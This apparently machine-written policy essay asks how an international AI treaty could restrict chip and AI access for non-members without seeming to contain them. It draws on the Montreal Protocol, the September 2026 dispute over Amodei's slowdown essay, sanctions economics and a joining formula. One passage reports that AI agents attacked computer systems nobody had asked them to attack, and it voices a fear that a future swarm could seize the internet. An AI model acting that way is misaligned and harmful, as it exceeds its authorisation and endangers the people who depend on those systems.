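# How an AI treaty could restrict outsiders without seeming to contain them

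## What AI denial measures are and why outsiders call them containment

An AI denial measure is a rule that withholds AI chips, chip-making equipment, computing services or models from a state. The United States already applies such rules to China through its export controls. Several proposals for an international AI agreement would make denial a joint policy, with members limiting dangerous AI development among themselves and refusing to supply states that stay outside. An outsider that does not slow down may overtake members that do, and withholding chips would make that difficult.

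The same rule leaves the outsider poorer and militarily weaker, and its government may well conclude that this was the purpose. Denial with that purpose is called containment. It is meant to keep a rival weaker whatever the rival does, unlike denial that ends when the rival changes its conduct. A state that sees an agreement as containment has little reason to join it and a strong reason to build its own supply of chips. A drafter who wants outsiders to join therefore has to consider how the restrictions look to them as well as whether the restrictions work.

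### What the chips do and who can make them

Developers train an AI model by running a program that adjusts billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model does well on an enormous number of examples. Running the finished model for users, called inference, takes far less computation per answer than training does, though a popular model gives a great many answers. Training and inference use the same specialised chips, which perform huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. Researchers measure the computation in a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia.

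The number of chips a state has limits how quickly it can train a large model. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a low-precision format, and a well-run cluster gets perhaps half of that in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about two years on sixteen H100s and twelve days on a thousand. A state with few chips can still train a large model in principle, but others will have more advanced models by the time it finishes.

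Very few firms can make these chips. Nvidia designs its chips and leaves the manufacturing to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. TSMC prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, supply nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processor. A few governments acting together can therefore cut off most of the world's supply. How long that will last is uncertain. Brussels Report, citing a Reuters investigation, reported that scientists in a Shenzhen laboratory had built a prototype of an advanced chip-making machine by December 2025. A prototype is a long way from factory production, but one would expect a state to develop its own machine if it doubts it will ever be allowed to buy one.

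Withholding chips slows a state's development of new AI models and limits how many AI workers it can use. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts American AI computing power at about nine times China's. This lets American developers run more experiments and more AI researchers in parallel, which speeds up the next model, and put more AI workers into the economy and, if needed, the military. Export controls explain only part of that gap. Brookings, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, also blames China's weaker domestic chips and much scarcer capital, and describes how Chinese companies have turned to more efficient algorithms and engineering to make up for the computers they lack.

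Those savings have helped Chinese developers narrow the gap with American ones. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index as putting the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at just 2.7 percent. Scores on standard tests tend to bunch together near the top, so that figure probably understates the American lead. Still, such a small gap despite a ninefold difference in computing power suggests that denial has so far limited how much AI China can run more than how good its best models are.

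Denial measures also block beneficial uses of AI. The same chips can be used to train a dangerous model or analyze hospital scans, so a state that cannot buy them loses both uses.

### Restricting states because they have not joined

The best-known treaty that restricts trade with outsiders is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 4 required the parties to ban imports of the first group of controlled chemicals from countries that had not joined, starting on 1 January 1990. In 1990 the parties extended the ban to cover exports of those chemicals to non-parties, starting on 1 January 1993. The article also set a timetable for dealing with products that contained the chemicals, and it committed the parties to discourage exports of the technology for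 making them. A factory owner could no longer escape the phase-out by moving to a country that had not joined, because factories there could not sell the chemicals to the parties.

An exemption in Article 4 is important for the AI case. A meeting of the parties may lift the trade bans for a non-party if it finds that the state fully complies with the protocol's limits and has submitted the data to show it. Exemption from the bans therefore depends on a state's conduct, although states usually qualify by signing.

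An AI treaty with a similar clause would contain a non-party restriction, which is a denial measure that members apply to states because those states have not joined. The analogy is imperfect, though, because the parties to the Montreal Protocol withheld chemicals they were giving up themselves. The members of an AI treaty would keep using AI chips in large numbers while refusing them to others, which looks much more like hoarding.

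The most detailed draft of such a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council. Members would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, already exceeded the upper limit about fourfold. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of H100s in 2025, outside a monitored facility. By the arithmetic above, a hidden cluster of that size would need two years to reach the prohibited limit. To deal with holdouts,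 the coalition would control exports of AI chips and the inputs for making them, add sanctions and visa bans where necessary, and disrupt a dangerous project as a last resort. States that joined could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### The dispute of September 2026

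China is a founder in that draft, but the proposal Beijing actually had to answer in autumn 2026 gave it a very different role.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, called on the AI industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. First, AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and this process could outpace anyone's ability to understand or control them. Second, a swarm of AI agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might be able to seize the entire internet. He proposed three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators and give them the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to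 the pace of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also used the essay to urge Washington to deny China powerful AI chips and the machines for making them, go after smugglers, and curb Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wanted action against distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

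The argument for combining a slowdown with chip denial is that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese ones, because slowing any more would let the Chinese projects pass them. A longer lead gives them more time for safety work, and chip denial lengthens the lead. The argument also assumes that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run the safety risks that American companies were trying to prevent. If those projects got away with it, he wrote, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

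Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of Amodei's argument "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei does not explain which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would have to be or how it would turn into military domination. Bauschard adds that a very large American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act, and cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or the American AI effort before the advantage became durable. Nobody has evidence of such a plan, but the scenario does show that a large lead can itself endanger the side that holds it.

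Beijing responded within two days. The commerce ministry saw the essay as more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony", according to Stan. The foreign ministry was milder, warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The Global Times described the essay as "packed with containment provisions" and called it a "Cold War playbook".

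Critics made several distinct complaints. In a Global Times report that the People's Daily republished as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang said the essay was contradictory because Amodei wanted China's cooperation on pacing while also wanting to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University saw a commercial motive, since cheap Chinese open models compete with Anthropic's products. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst in Qi's article, put it most bluntly, saying that a runner who is struggling to stay ahead would like everyone else to slow down.

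The Global Times editorial also claimed that the real aim was to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", which it said would make a loss of control over AI more likely, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). China's government had taken a similar position in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which opposed exclusive groups and ideological lines that obstruct other countries' AI development, along with technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures. China has since promoted its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. A treaty that a few Western states wrote and then used to cut off chips would match what the 2023 initiative opposed almost exactly.

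The Global Times is a state tabloid that chose experts who agreed with it, and Beijing wants the chips, so it would probably call any restriction containment. But the critics' best evidence comes from American statements. Amodei wrote that the measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Anthropic had argued in May 2026 for tighter controls so that democracies could secure a "commanding lead" by 2028. Chhabra (2025), in testimony to the US Senate's foreign relations committee, recommended ways to keep "as large of a lead as possible". President Trump responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". None of them said how large a lead would be enough.

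Some people who do not speak for the state share this distrust. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post that went viral in China, in which Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek, asked readers to guess what society would look like if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI forever. Liu wanted frontier AI to be open and cheap for everyone and did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. One engineer's post is weak evidence of national opinion, but engineers like Liu would have to live under any agreement on research.

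Some cooperation continued despite the quarrel. By the end of September, the White House had announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and the hotline did not require either side to give up chips.

### Five questions that separate conditional denial from containment

Motives are hard to prove, and a government can want safety and supremacy at once. The design of a rule is easier to inspect. Five questions bring out most of what an outsider would want to know:

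1. Who wrote the rule? A state has less cause to suspect a text that it helped to negotiate.
2. Whom does it bind? A rule that limits its authors as well as their rivals is harder to dismiss as a weapon.
3. How does a restricted state get out? Under conditional denial the state knows in advance what it must do, and doing it ends the restriction.
4. What stays available to it in the meantime? Denial aimed at dangerous development should leave room for hospitals, schools and ordinary business.
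5. Who decides? A body in which outsiders have some voice, or which at least has to give reasons, is less likely to change the test once they have passed it.

Article 4 does fairly well on these points. Governments negotiated it under the United Nations, accepted the same kind of limits themselves, left trade in other goods alone, and let a meeting of all the parties exempt a non-party that complied.

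Amodei's chip proposals are hard to defend against the charge of containment. The United States would write the rule, and Amodei, who is urging it to do so, runs a company that competes with Chinese developers. He did ask American companies to accept limits on their own pace, a real sacrifice that the Chinese critics mostly passed over, but those companies would keep their chips while China went without. The restriction also doesn't depend on what Chinese developers do. In July 2026, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei described the targets of tighter controls as authoritarian governments, including the Chinese Communist Party, which makes the test how a country is governed. A capability-neutral criterion would ignore which state is judged, whose ally it is and how advanced its AI already is.

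The proposal comes closest to containment in its terms for ending the restrictions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates the third step as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", so China could cooperate and still not get the chips. Washington alone would decide when to change any of the restrictions. The requested restrictions cover chips, the machines for making them, rented computing power abroad and the outputs of American models, which leaves China with its own industry and whatever less powerful hardware it can buy.

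A serious defence of denial without an exit is that good conduct may be impossible to verify. A state could promise good conduct, buy a hundred thousand chips and then withdraw from the treaty, and the sellers could not take the chips back. If nobody can check what a data centre is doing, a promise to change conduct is worth very little, and permanent denial may be the only kind that protects anyone. The case for an exit is strong if inspectors can monitor chips well after a sale, but otherwise offering one is a gamble.

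Other Americans have proposed using the same leverage while giving China a way to avoid it. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, with the Scher draft as one option. He would turn to slowing China down only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and would use the threat of throttling China to bring about a mutual deal. Both plans are coercive, and Beijing would surely say so. But both let China avoid the penalty by agreeing to limits that also apply to the United States, a choice that containment in the strict sense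 does not offer.

### Enforcement strength

A rule could satisfy all five questions and still achieve nothing, if outsiders can get the chips anyway. Enforcement strength is how well restrictions work, and it has four components:

- Coverage of supply is the share of the world's chips and chip-making equipment that the members control. If a non-member learned to mass-produce its own lithography machines, coverage would fall even though every member kept its word.
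- Detection of breaches is the chance that members notice a violation. An unexplained rise in electricity use at a warehouse might give away an undeclared data centre.
- Speed of response is the time between noticing a breach and acting on it. A thousand H100s can finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in twelve days, so a committee that meets twice a year would usually arrive too late.
- Durability of the coalition is the members' willingness to keep refusing sales when refusal costs them money or favours. One large supplier that trades its controls away for a better tariff deal can undo the restraint of all the others.

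The last of these is a current concern. Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), describes American policy as caught between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them robustly, and expects the result to be a muddled mix of the two.

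## When an outsider gains by joining

A government outside an AI treaty can stay out and keep its own AI programme, with whatever chips it can make, smuggle or rent, or it can join and accept limits and inspections in return for access to the members' chips. Denying it chips makes staying out less attractive. But denial can also persuade the government that the members will never really share, which makes joining less attractive too. Whether denial makes the government more or less likely to join depends on which effect is larger.

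Economists studied much the same problem long before AI, because environmental treaties also need the cooperation of states that would rather stay out.

### Why a trade threat can hold a treaty together

Every country benefits from a healthy ozone layer, including countries that did nothing to protect it, so each government has a reason to leave the expense to others, which economists call free riding. In *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1997) modelled what happens when treaty members can cut off trade with free riders. He found that a credible threat to do so can sustain full cooperation, provided the treaty also has a minimum participation clause, under which it takes effect only once enough states have joined. If the threat works, everyone joins and trade continues as before.

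The minimum-participation clause is needed because sanctions by a few countries do little harm. If three suppliers refuse to sell to an outsider, it can buy from a fourth. The three lose a customer without changing the outsider's mind, so they have good reason to give up. Once nearly all the suppliers belong, the outsider has nowhere else to go. A treaty that would collapse with few members can therefore hold with many, and the clause lets a government sign without the risk of being bound while membership is too small for the treaty to work. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals. For AI, the share of chip supply would be a better test than the number of states, because a hundred states without chip industries would have less leverage than the Netherlands,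 which alone can withhold the most advanced lithography machines.

An outsider must also believe that the members will carry out their threats. Barrett (2008) points out in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a punishment has to be harsh to change behaviour, but harsh punishments are usually less credible than mild ones. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem because enforcing its trade bans benefited members by preventing leakage, the economists' term for production moving to countries outside the treaty. According to Barrett, the members never had to impose the bans because the threat was enough.

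The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had a much weaker threat. Its members could stop a country that exceeded its emissions limit from trading emissions permits. But shutting out a large seller would have made permits more expensive for countries that had kept their promises, so those countries had little reason to enforce the ban.

Chip denial partly resembles both treaties. Withholding chips slows a project that the members fear, so they gain by carrying out the threat, as the Montreal parties did. But it also costs the sellers a great deal of money, and a member that doubts the danger will see only the lost sales. The threat is therefore credible only to the extent that the members share the belief that uncontrolled AI development is dangerous.

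William Nordhaus, another economist, tested a blunter threat in a 2015 paper on climate clubs. Club members would adopt the same minimum price on carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus simulated 15 regions of the world, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no club that demanded serious cuts held together. At $25 a ton, a tariff of a few percent brought in nearly every region, but at $100 even a 10 percent tariff left some outside.

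The penalty for staying out thus has to grow with the sacrifice members make, and proposed AI treaties demand very different sacrifices. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals that would start regulating training runs at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. A state that wants to train large models would give up far more under a ban starting at 10²¹ FLOP than under one starting at 10²⁵, and would need a much better reason to join.

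Nordhaus's result doesn't apply straightforwardly to chips. Tariffs raise revenue for the governments that impose them, while an export ban forfeits it. He also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate. Barrett warns that blunt trade restrictions in support of an agreement that others consider unfair may start a trade war, and China has the means to fight one. In November 2026, after new American chip curbs, Beijing extended its pause on export controls for gallium, germanium and antimony but kept the option of retaliating later, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Such retaliation would hurt the members and give the less committed ones a reason to drop their threat.

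### The record of environmental treaties

The Montreal Protocol gained 151 new parties after it took effect in 1989, but researchers disagree about how much its trade bans contributed. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* notes that some earlier work found the bans gave several countries reason enough to join. In a 2003 paper on the protocol, Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg dispute that the bans made joining more attractive.

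The question is very hard to settle from the Montreal Protocol alone. Every outsider faced the same trade clause, so no comparable group of states considered the treaty without it. Other incentives arrived at about the same time. In 1990, the year of the first import ban, the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists further advantages: a danger that was easy to explain, scientific agreement, available substitutes, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. Barrett adds that the companies making the harmful chemicals were the best placed to make the replacements. A government that joined in 1991 could have had several good reasons, and the fact that it joined doesn't show which of them mattered.

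*Using Trade Provisions* compares 647 environmental treaties concluded between 1945 and 2015. It sorts their trade provisions into those that restrict trade and those that encourage it, and counts how many states joined each treaty after it took effect. Among treaties of the same age and length, each additional restrictive provision was associated with about 15 percent more states joining. Provisions that encouraged trade made no detectable difference.

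A rise of 0.1 on a restrictiveness index that runs from 0 to 1 went with about 29 percent more accessions. Among treaties with the same number of original members, the figure was only 11 percent, which is barely distinguishable from chance. Some other features had stronger links to accessions. Treaties with the United States among the original members had nearly five times as many accessions as those without it, and treaties with a funding mechanism had about two and a half times as many as those without one.

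These are correlations, and negotiators don't choose trade restrictions at random. They may save restrictions for important treaties that many states would have joined anyway. The study also counts how many states joined, which is the wrong measure for AI because a treaty would score very well if fifty states without chip industries joined and China didn't.

There is better evidence for how restrictions can create pressure on a government from within. Members of the Atlantic tuna convention restrict imports of tuna caught by ships registered in non-member countries. The ships' owners pressed their governments to join, and Belize, Honduras, Panama, Sierra Leone and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines reformed their fishing practices and joined.

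With chips, industry lobbying could easily push China to stay out of a treaty. Chinese AI developers would gain from access to Nvidia's products, but Chinese chipmakers benefit from not having to compete with them. Ruwitch (2025), in *China rallies its own chip industry*, describes a domestic industry hurrying to overcome the Western restrictions. Each year the restrictions last, that industry gains customers and political weight, whereas the tuna fleets had nothing comparable to gain by staying out.

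### A condition for joining

A short formula brings these considerations together. It uses six quantities:

- *A* is the value to the state of full access to the members' chips and AI services.
- *s* is the share of *A* that it can obtain from outside the treaty, through its own factories, other suppliers or smuggling.
- *q* is the chance, as the state sees it, that the members will really deliver the promised access after it joins.
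- *F* is any money or other transfer that it receives for joining.
- *C* is the cost of complying, such as inspections and monitoring equipment.
- *P* is the value of the AI programme that it would have to give up.

A state that stays outside gets *sA* and keeps *P*. A state that joins can expect *qA* plus *F*, minus *C*. It therefore gains by joining if

(*q* − *s*)*A* + *F* > *C* + *P*

The following numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves. If *A* is 100, *C* is 10 and *P* is 20, the left-hand side must exceed 30.

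| Situation | *s* | *q* | *F* | Left-hand side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate denial, little trust | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 20 | Stays out |
| Moderate denial, more trust | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 50 | Joins |
| Tighter denial, trust unchanged | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 40 | Joins |
| Tighter denial, trust damaged | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 20 | Stays out |
| Strong domestic chip industry | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 20 | Stays out |
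| The same, with a payment | 0.6 | 0.8 | 15 | 35 | Joins |

Denial works by lowering *s*. Cutting *s* from 0.3 to 0.1 brings in a state that would otherwise have refused, as long as its trust, *q*, stays at 0.5. If the cut also lowers *q* to 0.3, the difference between *q* and *s* is still 0.2, so the members have made the outsider poorer and are no closer to a treaty. Because the formula depends on that difference, tighter denial backfires whenever it lowers *q* by more than it lowers *s*.

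A government that reads the treaty as containment has a low *q*, because it expects the members to find an excuse to withhold the chips once it has signed. If *q* falls below *s*, it would reject the offer without a payment, even if complying were no burden and it had no programme to give up.

The formula also gives the number of suppliers a treaty needs. Suppose there are ten equal suppliers and an outsider can get a tenth of *A* from each one that hasn't joined. With *q* at 0.8 and no payment, the outsider joins only if *s* is below 0.5, so at least six of the ten must refuse to sell. If only five refused, the outsider would be indifferent between joining and staying out.

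Barrett argues that trade restrictions must also apply to members that break the rules, since otherwise a state could join for the benefits and ignore the limits. A chip treaty needs such a clause. But the clause also affects *q*, because it gives the other members a lawful way to cut off a state after it has joined, and a suspicious government will take that into account.

The formula assumes that a state which joins and doesn't get the promised access ends up with no access at all. That is roughly true if joining means closing its own chip factories. If the state could keep them as a fallback, it would still have *sA* when the promise failed, and its expected gain in access from joining would be *q*(1 − *s*)*A*. In the first row of the table that gain is 35, so the state joins after all. Letting new members keep their chip factories, under inspection, therefore makes joining much less risky.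 It also makes leaving easier, because a state with working factories would lose less if it were cut off.

### Estimating *s* and *q* for China

The evidence on *s* is mixed. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* puts one year's output of Huawei's newest AI chips at 750,000, which it equates to less than 1 percent of the computing capacity American competitors produce. That suggests a very low *s*. But *s* measures value, and China also has imported chips, rented data centres abroad and the efficient algorithms that have kept its best models close behind American ones.

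Schiffer (2026), in *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. But Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, thinks that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down have misread China's capabilities. Both could be right if denial limits how much AI China can run more than how good its models are. In that case, *s* is fairly high for training and low for everyday use, and the members' most attractive offer would be a large supply of chips for running permitted models.

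Nobody can measure *q* directly, but Chinese commentary implies that it is low. The experts in Qi's article believed that Americans who want a slowdown and Americans who oppose one are both trying to contain China. If they are right, the chips won't arrive whichever side wins in Washington. American officials have done little to correct this impression. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom Qi cites, said it was important to stay ahead of China, and the new chip curbs of November 2026 came at about the time of a friendly summit between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. Distrust may also reduce *A*, since a chip is worth less to a buyer who expects the supplier to cut off the next shipment. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) maintained that China did not want the chips Washington had just cleared for sale.

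If *q* and *s* were both 0.3 in the invented example, access would give China no reason to join. The members would have to pay more than 30 to bring it in, and raising *q* would probably cost them less.

For smaller outsiders, *s* depends partly on what China does. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework sorted countries into tiers and put limits on chip exports to the middle tier. The Trump administration announced that May that it would withdraw the rule. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that middle-tier countries would resent depending on Washington's goodwill and would either seek promotion to the top tier or move closer to China. If China stayed outside a treaty and had chips to export, it would raise *s* for every other outsider.

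### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no term for safety. If a treaty makes a catastrophe less likely, every state benefits, including those outside, so the left-hand side should include only the extra safety that a state creates by joining. For a small country with no large AI projects, that is close to zero. For China it could be very large, because the United States is unlikely to slow down for long without China. An extra 15 for safety would be enough to make the state in the first row of the table join. But a government that doesn't believe in the danger, for example because it regards the warnings as an American trick, will value the extra safety at zero.

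Status can make a state more or less willing to join. A state may feel that signing a text written by its rivals means accepting a lower rank, but it may gain prestige if it helped to write the text. Governments seldom admit to such motives, which are hard to measure. A payment might even make a state less willing to join if it took the payment as an insult.

Military fear could outweigh everything else. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an opinion column, recounts a conversation in Beijing in which the columnist brought up how the United States and the Soviet Union gradually built nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark is weak evidence, but the worry is easy to understand. A government that sees its AI programme as protection against attack will put a very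 high value on *P*, and cheap chips for hospitals won't make up for losing it. Limits on the rival's programme might, because they reduce the need for that protection.

The formula also describes a single moment, while *s* changes over time. Denial lowers *s* at first, but it also encourages the outsider to build its own industry, which later raises *s* again. In the invented example, with *q* at 0.8, a state joins when *s* is 0.3 and refuses when *s* is 0.6. A government therefore has a reason to wait if it expects its factories to improve, and members that intend to trade access for restraint have a reason to offer that trade early.

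### Threatening China into a deal

Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse permanent second place. We can add this to the formula as an extra loss from joining, which combines lost status with military fear. Suppose that *s* is 0.3 and China trusts the members completely, so that *q* is 1. The left-hand side is then 70. China would still refuse to join if the extra loss were more than 40, and Beijing could easily judge it to be higher than that.

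The threat to throttle China's AI development has a purpose even if the proposed deal is fair and binds both countries. If China expects to catch up anyway, it can reject a fair offer and hold out for a better one. Throttling lowers *s* and makes holding out worse for China.

The main objection is that the threat also lowers *q*. A government that cuts off supplies to force a signature has shown that it could do so again afterwards. Suppose a state has *s* at 0.3 and *q* at 0.8, so that joining is worth 50 against a cost of 30. If a threat cuts *s* to 0.1 and *q* to 0.5, joining is worth only 40. The state still signs, but its margin has fallen from 20 to 10. If *q* fell to 0.4, joining would be worth exactly what it cost, and any further loss of trust would keep the state out. A threat is most useful against a state that already trusts the members fairly well and simply prefers to wait,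 and China doesn't seem much like that.

The throttling must also come with an offer that Washington is willing to honour, because without one it would be containment, whatever its advocates had intended. By mid-September 2026 both Trump and Xi had rejected a slowdown, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

Threats don't always destroy trust. Barrett describes how the United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002 and lost the resulting case at the World Trade Organization. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including Florida citrus fruit, to take effect less than a year before a presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the deadline, and neither side had considered leaving the organisation. The European threat was open and limited, and it ended as soon as the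 United States complied. But the United States had already agreed to the rules it was breaking, and a panel that neither side controlled had ruled on the case. China has accepted no such rules on AI, so it would have to rely on Washington's promise to stop the throttling.

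## Writing restriction criteria that apply to every state alike

An outside government has more reason to believe a promise of access if the treaty states exactly what that government must do and holds members to the same requirements. The wording of the restriction criteria therefore affects *q*, the outsider's trust in the members, long before anyone delivers chips.

Drafters can restrict named states, every state that has not joined, or any state that does certain things, such as building a secret data centre. Actual rules often combine these criteria, and a membership rule can in practice work much like a list of named states.

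### Country lists

The most ambitious list so far was in the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy American AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. Everyone else fell into a middle group. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the limits on this group. A middle-group country could import up to 50,000 H100-equivalents between 2025 and 2027, or twice as many if its government signed an agreement with Washington. A single company could buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Large cloud companies that met strict security standards could exceed the national cap, but could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group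 country.

The limits depended partly on conduct, since companies earned higher ones by securing their data centres. But a country's group depended mostly on its relations with the United States. Spain was in the favoured group and Portugal in the middle one, so a data centre in Lisbon faced limits that an identical one in Madrid did not. India and Israel, also in the middle group, complained about their exclusion.

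The rule described no way for a country to move up. Carnegie recommended telling governments that promotion was possible, while leaving the required reforms vague to preserve American bargaining power. That may be good bargaining, but a government that doesn't know which reforms are required can't decide to make them, and has no grounds for complaint when the United States demands more.

The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply, so nobody knows how well the caps would have worked.

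An exporter can check a country list in seconds, and a government can add a name overnight, but smugglers can also use the list to find countries that aren't covered. The United States put controls on Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, partly to stop chips from reaching China through them, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. Carnegie expected controls there to shift the smuggling again, perhaps to India or Latin America.

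### Membership tests

Restricting every non-member avoids naming any country, and the rule is easy to apply because a state either has joined or hasn't. But the rule is fair only if any state can join. If the existing members can reject an applicant without giving reasons, they can keep out the same countries that a list would have named.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a membership test with a ranking of the goods by danger. It bans chemical weapons for every member, unlike the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep their weapons and forbids them to the rest. Its trade rules sort chemicals into three schedules:

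- Schedule 1 covers nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with few uses outside weapons. Members may transfer them only to one another, and only for purposes such as medical research.
- Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some industrial uses. Since April 2000, members have had to limit trade in them to other members.
- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which goes into plastics and which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War. Members may sell these to a non-member if its government certifies in writing who will use them, that the use is a permitted one, and that nobody will pass them on.

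A non-member can still supply its ordinary factories, although the members have to rely on its assurances. The Australia Group, an export control club, adds its own rules.

Scher and colleagues rank AI hardware in a similar way. Members would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another and refuse them to non-members. Other advanced chips could go to non-members with the approval of the treaty's technical body. Sales of chip-making equipment would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, even when the buyer was a member, because a factory can keep making chips for years after its owner leaves the treaty. The council would judge the "risk of diversion or withdrawal", which means predicting a state's intentions, and a rival would probably fare worse than an ally with the same record.

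Taiwan could hardly join a treaty that China led, because Beijing does not accept that Taiwan is a state. The rule on non-members, if read literally as a strict membership test, would then stop Dutch lithography machines from reaching TSMC, the members' main chipmaker. Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan accept the treaty's principles and inspections without signing, as it already does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is a conduct test, since Taiwan would keep its access by behaving like a member. Members would then find it hard to justify refusing other non-members the same arrangement.

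### Conduct tests

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol names no country, according to UNEP's *Article 4* page, and paragraph 8 contains an exemption open to any non-member that complies. In 1992 the parties offered this exemption to non-members that confirmed by 31 March 1993 that they fully complied with the production and trade controls and supplied supporting data, according to a summary by the Global Atmosphere Division. A ten-member committee of the parties examined such data. UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* page also lists a separate decision on Colombia, which joined the protocol in 1993, and later decisions on states that had not accepted the protocol's 1990 amendment.

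An AI treaty could copy the requirement for both compliance and proof, but it should change the last step. Under paragraph 8 the parties *may* allow trade with a state that complies, so a hostile majority could refuse, and a suspicious government would expect it to.

In a dispute about shrimp, the World Trade Organization (WTO) had to decide what makes a conduct test fair. American rules required shrimp boats to fit their nets with escape hatches for sea turtles, and a 1989 law banned shrimp imports from countries that Washington had not certified as protecting turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a government may restrict trade to protect turtles, but it ruled that the United States had discriminated arbitrarily and unjustifiably. American officials had demanded essentially the same programme everywhere, whatever the local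 conditions. They had given Caribbean and western Atlantic countries three years to adapt but the complainants about four months, and had negotiated seriously with only some countries. Applicants got no hearing, no written reasons for a refusal and no chance to appeal. The ban even covered shrimp caught using the escape hatches if the boats came from an uncertified country.

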